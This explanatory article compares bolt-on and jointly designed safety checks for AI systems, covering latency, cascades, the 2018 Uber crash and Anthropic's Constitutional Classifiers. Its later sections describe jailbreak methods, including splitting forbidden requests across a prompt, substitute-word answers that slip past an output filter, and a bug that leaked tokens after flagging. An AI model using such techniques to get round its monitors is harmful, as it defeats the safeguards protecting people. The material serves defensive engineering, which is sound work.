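# Safety, Latency and Cost in Deployed AI Systems: Separate Safety Checks or Joint Design

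## What a safety check costs and where it can be placed

A safety check on a deployed AI system automatically tests an input, output or action and can block, change, escalate or record it. Engineers often call these checks guardrails. Most checks on language models are classifiers, models that sort text or actions into classes such as harmful and harmless. They range from tiny models to language models as capable as the one they protect. Developers add these checks because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an account of the misuse checks on Google's Gemini models.

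Every safety check takes time and computing power, and sometimes blocks harmless work. Under sequential design, a developer first makes the system fast and cheap, then adds safety checks as a separate stage. Under integrated design, the developer chooses safety, speed and cost together, so that each constrains the others from the start. Which design works better depends a good deal on how much time and computing power a check uses and how often it blocks harmless work, and these depend on where in the path of a request the check runs.

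### How a language model serves a request

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a request into three phases. First, the request waits for a free slot on the hardware. In the second phase, prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In the third, decode, the model produces one token per step and adds it to the input for the next step, until a special token ends the reply. The server stores intermediate results in the KV cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step. Chat services stream the reply, sending each token to the user as soon as the model produces it.

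Raw computation limits the speed of prefill, while memory access limits decode. A safety classifier that reads a text and returns a single verdict does nearly all its work in prefill, but one that writes out its reasoning first has to decode token by token, like a chatbot. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guard to reason in its internal states instead of in text. It ran 12.9 times as fast as a guard that writes out its reasoning, and matched its accuracy.

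### Misses, false alarms, waiting and computing

How safe a check is depends on its false negative rate, or miss rate, which is the share of harmful items it lets through. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) expresses these rates as the conditional probabilities P(pass | harmful) and P(reject | harmless), and adds the expected extra delay, E[Δt], as another burden on users.

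Miss rates and false positive rates are conditional probabilities, so the number of requests a check wrongly blocks depends on how rare harm is. If a hypothetical service gets a million requests a day, a thousand of them harmful, a check with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false positive rate stops 950 harmful requests and lets 50 through. It also stops 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. Kramár and colleagues considered rarity when they chose thresholds for their probes. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, and a miss two and a half times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

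No design removes both errors for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists, even when the policy is precisely written. The result concerns perfect accuracy over infinitely many possible outputs. It gives no error rates and does not rule out guards that rarely fail in practice.

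Latency is the time a user or a program waits, and one number doesn't describe it well. Time to first token runs from the arrival of the request to the first token of the reply. If a check holds tokens back, the user instead notices the time to first visible token, which *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) lists as a separate measure. Time to last token covers the whole request.

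A chat service that produces 50 tokens a second is much faster than its readers, whose typical speed Agrawal and colleagues put at 6. Readers would barely notice a check that slows the stream to 40 tokens a second, but they would notice a pause before the first word. When a program uses the reply, the total time matters. In a 2024 trace of coding requests on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Agrawal and colleagues reproduce, the median reply was eight tokens long. At 50 tokens a second, a reply of that length takes 160 ms to generate, and a 150 ms check nearly doubles the total time.

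Averages also hide the slowest requests, so engineers report the 95th and 99th percentiles, the waiting times that only 5% and 1% of requests exceed. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting both alongside the median. Running several checks in sequence makes slow requests more common. If each check is slow for 1% of requests, independently of the others, then 4.9% of requests that pass through five checks will encounter at least one slow check.

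Agents carry out tasks through a series of tool calls, and a safety check at every call adds delay. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard for agents. In its tests, each check took 600 ms and an average task needed 4.2 checks, for a total of 2.5 seconds, or about 7% of the task's total time.

The computing cost of a safety check is easiest to state as compute overhead, which is the extra computation the check needs as a percentage of the computation used by the system it protects. Kramár and colleagues estimate that passing every exchange to a second model of comparable capability could double the cost, an overhead of 100%.

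### Before, during or after the reply

A blocking check must return a result before the system shows text or acts. A parallel check runs while the system is producing its answer. An after-the-fact check runs once the answer or action is complete, so it can detect and respond to a problem but not prevent it.

In a hypothetical system, a model produces its first token after 300 ms and then writes 50 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply takes about 10.3 seconds. A safety check takes 150 ms, regardless of the text's length.

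| Where the 150 ms check runs | First visible word | Reply complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 300 ms | about 10.3 s |
| On the prompt, blocking | 450 ms | about 10.5 s |
| On the prompt, in parallel | 300 ms | about 10.3 s |
| On the whole reply, before any of it appears | about 10.5 s | about 10.5 s |
| On each 50-token piece, before it appears | about 1.5 s | about 10.5 s |

The same check can thus cost the user nothing, or make the wait for the first word 35 times as long.

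The parallel check adds almost no delay for the user. Its verdict arrives at 150 ms, before the model has produced anything, so it can still stop the reply. The provider, however, pays for computation on requests that the check then stops. If the verdict took 600 ms, about 15 tokens would already be on the user's screen.

The last row of the table assumes that the model keeps writing while each piece is checked. If the model pauses for each check, ten checks add 1.5 seconds and the reply ends at about 11.8 seconds.

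*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks a reply one token at a time, holding back each token until a small module that reads the model's internal states has scored the reply so far. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the check increased the time to the first token from 104 to 127 ms and the time for a 1,024-token reply from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or about 12%. These timings are for one request at a time, and the delay might be different on a busy server that handles many at once. Some harmful text still reaches the user, because harm that builds up over a reply becomes recognisable only after some of it has been written. For example, one test prompt asked for euphemistic ridicule of a person's weight. The system raised the alarm at token 105 and cut off the rest, but four of the taunts had already gone to the user.

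In one test, waiting for the whole reply before running the safety check reduced false alarms but didn't stop more attacks. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails with its own experiments, ran the same guard models on the prompt alone and on the prompt and reply together. WildGuard, an open moderation model, wrongly flagged more than 10% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts when it read only the prompt, and under 5% when it also read the reply. The share of attacks that succeeded against guard and model together was similar, at 14% with the prompt check and 16% with the later one.

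### Cascades and the arithmetic of chained checks

A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious items to a costlier one. The average cost per request is

cost = cheap check + escalated share × costly check

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good check adds 20% to the computation of every request. If a filter adds 1% and escalates 5% of requests to that check, the total added computation is 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 2%, a tenth as much. The cascade uses less computation than running the good check on every request as long as the escalated share is below 1 minus the ratio of the filter's added computation to the check's, here 1 − 1%/20% = 95%.

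*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) uses the same formula for delay, adding the time for dispatch and the slow check to the time of the fast check when the fast one is unsure. In a live test, 7 of 130 queries went on to the larger model, and the average wait was 41.6 ms. But the fast check took 39 ms by itself on an ordinary processor, while the larger model needed only 22 ms on its accelerator chip, so sending everything straight to the larger model might well have been quicker. The cascade saves work on the accelerator but saves the user no time. It also worsens tail latency, since an escalated request has to wait for both checks.

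The share of items escalated depends on a setting, and a bad setting can undo the saving. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a filter for toxic text that scored each item from 0 to 1, with a decision threshold at 0.15, and escalated everything within 0.15 of the threshold. That band, from 0 to 0.30, included most of the samples, and the delay was 75 ms. With a band of 0.05 on either side of the threshold, the delay was 59 ms.

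Cascades also give up some safety, because catch rates multiply. A simple cascade stops a harmful item only if a first check, which uses little compute, flags it and a second check, which uses more, also flags it. If the first check catches 90% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those that reach it, the cascade catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. False alarm rates also multiply. If each check wrongly flags 2% of the harmless items it receives, the cascade blocks only 0.04% of harmless items.

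When either of two checks can block on its own, the pair catches more than one check would but also raises more false alarms. If each check misses 10%, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the pair catches 99%. The false alarm rates nearly add up, to about 4%. The 99% holds only if the checks err independently, and checkers that learned from similar examples probably won't.

Designers of cascades therefore set the cheap first check to flag more exchanges than are harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers the filters that the AI company Anthropic developed for its Claude models, describes a first stage with a threshold set to flag the vast majority of known attacks and send them to the second stage. Flagging a harmless exchange does little damage at the first stage, because the exchange goes to a better classifier instead of being refused immediately.

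Kramár and colleagues first check each prompt with a cheap probe, a small classifier that runs on the protected model's internal activations. The probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, blocks those that score above a second, and sends the rest to a language model. The language model handled fewer than 10% of the prompts, yet the combined system made fewer weighted errors than the language model did when it classified every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

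### Three meanings of "sequential"

Writers on safety checks use "sequential" in three senses, none of which implies another. In "sequential design", it describes a development process in which a team turns to safety only after settling speed and price. It can also describe the path of a request, when a check runs before or after the model rather than while the model is running. Finally, it can describe an architecture in which the checker is a separate component with its own weights.

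Wei and colleagues trained their token-by-token guard on top of a finished model without changing the model's weights. The guard was therefore added separately, even though it reads the model's internal states while the model generates its reply.

Uber did the reverse. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes the company's separate model, which checks each request before it reaches a customer-facing agent and each answer before it reaches the user. Requests and answers must wait for these checks, so the team set a latency limit of under 100 ms and chose the model by considering misses, false alarms and delay together. The limit ruled out models accessed through other companies' APIs, because network and serving delays repeatedly pushed them over it.

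Among the models that Uber could run itself, the smallest met the limit with a median of 81 ms but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Larger models were not always slower. A model with 8 billion parameters took 170 ms, while the one Uber deployed, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any token, took 95 ms and approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests. A related model took 150 ms but approved only 7% of a general set of adversarial requests, against 15% for the deployed model. Uber therefore still had to trade safety against latency under joint design. Knowing both figures, it accepted about twice as many misses on that set in exchange for a wait 55 ms shorter.

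### The case for each approach

The argument for integrated design is older than language models. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, traces it to the American missile programmes of the 1950s, in which each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component and problems at the interfaces went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within eighteen months of the missiles becoming operational. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of whole systems, so nobody can tell whether a spacecraft is safe by examining a single valve. She reports that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the early stages of a project, and argues that adding protective equipment after the design is finished is usually more expensive and less effective. Her figures come from aerospace, where designs stay fixed for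 years. A provider can replace a language model or its filter far more easily than an airframe, so addressing safety late may be less of a disadvantage.

Leveson's book chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* describes the method in practice. Engineers analyze hazards throughout the project and use the results to constrain design decisions as they make them. The chapter also warns that accidents often happen because later changes to a system or its surroundings break the assumptions of the original analysis. A check that engineers have fitted closely to one version of a model runs this risk when the next version replaces it.

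Chen points out that a separate guard can be used with any model, including one that a company rents through an API, whereas a probe works only with the model whose activations it reads. Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this. GradientCuff, a method that relies on the protected model's own gradients, worked well on Llama-3-8B but lost much of its effect on the more weakly trained Vicuna-13B. GuardReasoner, a separate guard model, cut the attack success rate from 24% to 14% on Llama and from 65% to 16% on Vicuna. A checker that shares no parts with the system is also less likely to fail when the system does. However, GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and it was among the slowest and most memory-intensive guardrails tested. No guardrail was best on security, speed and usefulness together.

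Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, generalize this pattern and hypothesize that any reduction in misses must reduce usefulness or increase false alarms or delay. This is true of a single checker whose operator moves the threshold up or down, but it is too strong as a claim about all possible designs. Sai and colleagues' guard kept its accuracy while removing most of its delay, and the Gemini cascade cut the cost of a language-model check by a factor of fifty with no sign of lost accuracy. Both gains came from redesigning the checker, without changing the model it protects.

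## A one-second delay in a self-driving car: the Uber crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

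### From detection to impact

The driving system found objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then used the class and the object's past positions to predict its path. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving system's classification and response |
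|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
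| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Pause ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect this. The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because of her.

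### One second to rule out a false alarm

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it added the step because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

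Waiting for more evidence is a common way to reduce false alarms, and it worked for the guard model in Wang and colleagues' tests. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective". But a car keeps moving while its software waits. In Tempe, the system recognised the emergency 4.4 seconds after first detecting the woman, and action suppression then used 1.0 of the 1.2 seconds left before impact.

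A second rule made the delay more dangerous. After the pause, the system applied the permitted braking only if it could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. A longer delay therefore made it more likely that the system would not brake hard at all.

Removing action suppression alone would probably not have prevented the collision. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and when it ended a second later, about 3.5 metres remained. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. But Uber's software limited deceleration to 0.71 g and would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. The recorded speeds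 suggest that braking within those limits from the start of the pause would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph.

### The other brake and the human operator

The XC90 came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, and that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's.

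Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be optimistic, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the real car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed for Volvo's pedestrian protection. A track test by Thatcham Research in Britain gives some independent support. The test used the same model at the same speed, and the car either avoided a moving dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

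Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's system was delaying its response, so the operator was the last safeguard. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, one second after action suppression began. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

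Uber had weakened this check too. In autumn 2017 it cut the operators in each car from two to one, who also had to record events on a tablet. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer. People who approve the actions of software agents have the same difficulty.

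### What the NTSB found and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB did not include action suppression in its statement of probable cause, but it separately found that the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable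 had increased the risk.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 and later limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. Before then it had shortened the suppression period in stages, watching for side effects, and then removed it. The revised system braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of an impact, and its braking could build up four times as fast. It also kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

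Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on during automated driving. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies worked out which system should have priority when both commanded the brakes. The problems that had kept the independent brake off could therefore be solved, but only by engineering the two systems together. Uber also put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department.

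Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but this is limited evidence about the original problem because the cars were now driving at 25 mph or less instead of up to 45. A simulation of the crash with newer software is more informative. In the simulation, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Better perception and prediction allowed the system to respond early, so it no longer had to choose between emergency braking and waiting for confirmation.

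### A simple checker for a complex controller

The NTSB's call for layers of redundancy has a counterpart in control engineering called the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha discussed in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, the system switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to gain the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second.

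*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides the design into four parts. A primary controller normally runs the system and may be too complex to verify fully. A monitor checks for approaching violations of safety limits, a backup controller can bring the system to safety, and decision logic switches between the two controllers. Engineers concentrate their verification on the last three parts, which they keep simple. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup can be much less capable than the primary controller. For a car, it might only need to brake to a stop. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to autonomous systems that run on deep learning.

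*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one form of the decision logic. In each control cycle, the logic calculates what would happen if the system followed the complex controller for one more interval and the backup from then on. If the system would stay safe, the logic lets the complex controller's command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over while it can still keep the system safe.

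For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a simplified version of the test is

distance to obstacle > speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and a braking rate of 7 m/s², the car needs 28.6 metres to stop. If the checker takes 0.1 seconds to respond, it has to start responding about 31 metres from the obstacle. If it takes a full second, it has to start at about 49 metres, when it is harder to tell whether a pedestrian will still be in the way. A slow checker will therefore either act too late or raise more false alarms.

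Engineers also call a design doer/checker when one component performs a task and an independent one can veto it. The case for separation is that a team can change or retrain the doer without having to prove the whole system safe again, provided the checker is independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) propose testing this by imagining that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design and tries to compromise safety in the worst possible way. If the doer could succeed, it is itself a safety component, and engineers must build it to that standard. Uber's arrangement fails the test, because Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's driving system was engaged.

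A separate checker still has to run within the system's time budget. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the decision logic and the backup controller run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that stops either one removes the protection. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* explains that guaranteeing this time is difficult on modern hardware because caches, pipelines and memory hierarchies make running times vary widely. Engineers have trouble establishing the true worst case, and if they reserve time for a very cautious estimate, most of it goes unused. They can design the checker's logic separately, but they have to plan its processor time together with that of everything else running on the same processor.

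A simple checker can't recognise every safe manoeuvre, so it blocks some harmless ones. Engineers can make it more permissive by adding detail, but then they have more to verify. Letting the doer override the checker when the doer's confidence is high would avoid the false alarms, but a faulty doer could then override the checker too.

### Separate checkers in current driverless cars

Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, uses both integrated design and a separate checker. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) rejects the idea of building capability first and adding safety later. Waymo's cars still have a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the paths the driving model proposes. Waymo designed the model to produce explicit descriptions of objects and road features alongside its internal representations, partly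 to make this validation possible.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the validation layer tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo found its larger vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, too slow for real-time control, so it uses them to give the driver hints about unusual scenes while faster components handle immediate reactions.

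Waymo's validation layer also uses AI, which makes it harder to verify than the simple checker of the Simplex design. Its independence also depends on where it gets its information, because a checker that relied on the driving model's list of objects could repeat a mistake like the one in Tempe, where the system misclassified the woman from the start. Zoox (2026), another robotaxi company, addresses this problem by giving its collision checker its own perception and algorithms. The checker examines the main system's planned path and determines whether to intervene. Neither company's account gives its checker's response time or false alarm rate.

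False alarms can injure people too. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles that had braked unnecessarily hard, according to Zoox's recall chronology. One vehicle had braked for a cyclist alongside it, and the other had wrongly predicted a collision. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated hard braking by Zoox vehicles and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that they had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. In the recall, Zoox attributed the problem to its driving software and did not single out the separate collision checker. Zoox initially considered the braking not to be a safety defect, because such situations were unlikely and the harm was minor, but it recalled the software in March 2025. It had already updated the whole fleet by November 2024, and reported that neither problem had recurred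 since April 2024.

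## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: from 24% extra compute to about 1%

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, ran separately from Claude, much as Zoox's collision checker ran separately from the system it protected. It added about 24% to the computation Claude needed. By January 2026 Anthropic had a version that added about 1%, partly because its first stage reads Claude's internal activations.

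### Two classifiers in 2025

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on the vast majority of questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

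The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that describe permitted and forbidden content. The chemistry rules, for instance, permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model writes example conversations from the rules, and automated steps translate them, paraphrase them and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains its classifiers on the results. When a new threat appears, the company can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

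The 2025 system had an input classifier that read the prompt and an output classifier that read the reply without the prompt. The output classifier scored the reply at every token and stopped the stream if the score crossed a threshold. Because it couldn't interpret encoded replies, Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set them up.

Sharma and colleagues wanted filters that kept the extra computation and delay reasonable, preserved streaming and the time to first token, and rarely blocked legitimate users. An early prototype, designed mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 to outsiders who could break it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody submitted a jailbreak that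 got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But jailbreaks are much easier to block with a filter that refuses nearly half of all traffic, which is too much for practical use.

One submission seemed to succeed completely, but a bug in the serving software had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper on the redesign, lists reliable infrastructure as a security requirement for this reason.

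To make a usable version, the team wrote more rules about permitted content and built the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms on harmless test conversations under fixed limits. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated attacks seeking information about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

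This version needed an estimated 23.7% more computation, assuming an efficient implementation. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. That increase applies only to the rules on chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

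Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces across a long prompt and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to answer in substitute words whose meaning was clear only from the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive.

Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

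Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. It scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it, using the prompt as context. Caching avoids reprocessing the whole conversation for each batch. Anthropic didn't need to train a new type of classifier, because its existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges.

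The exchange classifier required about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. Anthropic compared it with a version of the older design in which a small model checked the replies. The exchange classifier, a larger model based on Claude Haiku 3.5, checked both prompts and replies.

Anthropic tested both designs by paying people to try to break them, a practice called red-teaming. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each, while the only attack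 to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the older design's, but both counts are small. If the two designs were equally hard to break, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it has access to the context that the attackers had been exploiting.

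### A cascade of two classifiers

To bring the cost down, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller model costs about a third as much to run and reads all traffic. It passes about 10% of exchanges to a second classifier, based on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. If the second classifier's cost on all traffic is 1, the cascade formula gives

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

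The first stage accounts for 0.33 of this 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share that the paper reports.

The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier, with more efficient serving, reduced compute by a factor of three without the cascade. The cascade accounted for the remaining factor of 1.8, a little less than the 2.3 that the formula gives.

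Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade over 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No attack in the paid programme got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The first stage used 77% of the compute, so reducing the second stage's compute further would have saved little. The next large saving had to come from the first-stage model, which processed everything.

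### How a linear probe works

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model computes these anyway to choose its next word. A linear probe reuses them. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 becoming 0.5. In Anthropic's probe, ψ joins the activations from every layer. When the team used fewer layers, more attacks got through.

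Such a probe needs very little arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a 27-billion-parameter model from Gemma, Google's family of open models, and counts 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. With one multiplication and one addition per activation, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. This comparison covers only arithmetic, and extracting activations from fast serving software also takes engineering work.

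If a probe judged each token separately, a single odd word could push its score over the threshold and stop a harmless reply. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, so the average rises far only when signs of harm appear consistently. Shorter and much longer windows gave worse results. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives older scores gradually less weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

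### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

A streaming check has to judge a reply before it is complete, but each training example has only one label, for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. The label for that paragraph is "harmful" in the first exchange and "harmless" in the second. A standard training method, which counts every token equally, would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the harmless paragraph.

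Anthropic's solution is a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimize, and the softmax weights decide how much each position in the text contributes to it:

weight at position t = exp(z_t / τ) / sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all positions s

Here z_t is the smoothed score at position t, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Anthropic used τ = 1.

In an invented example with three positions, the smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 3, which classify the first two positions as harmless and the third as harmful. The third position receives 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the total penalty is only about 0.06, because the low scores for the harmless opening carry almost no weight. With equal weights, the penalty would be 2.7, and training would push the probe to raise its scores for that opening. If the exchange is harmless, the softmax-weighted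 penalty is about 3, because nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm. This large penalty suits a streaming check, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in its training data. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it further. The full probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which matters less for a first stage that can pass them on.

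### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

Anthropic found that the scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier were less correlated than those of its two separate classifiers, although all were trained on similar examples. Reading activations seems to provide information that reading the text alone does not. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

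On the same test exchanges, a cascade that ran the Haiku classifier only on exchanges flagged by the probe stopped more attacks than running the classifier on every exchange, with about a hundredth of the compute. These attacks had already been collected, so nobody had designed them to evade the probe. The team also chose the averaging weights that worked best on the test data, which can make results look better than they are, but equal weights worked almost as well.

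In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The verdict on those depends on a weighted combination of both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A strong score from one can therefore outweigh a weak score from the other, which a simple cascade does not allow.

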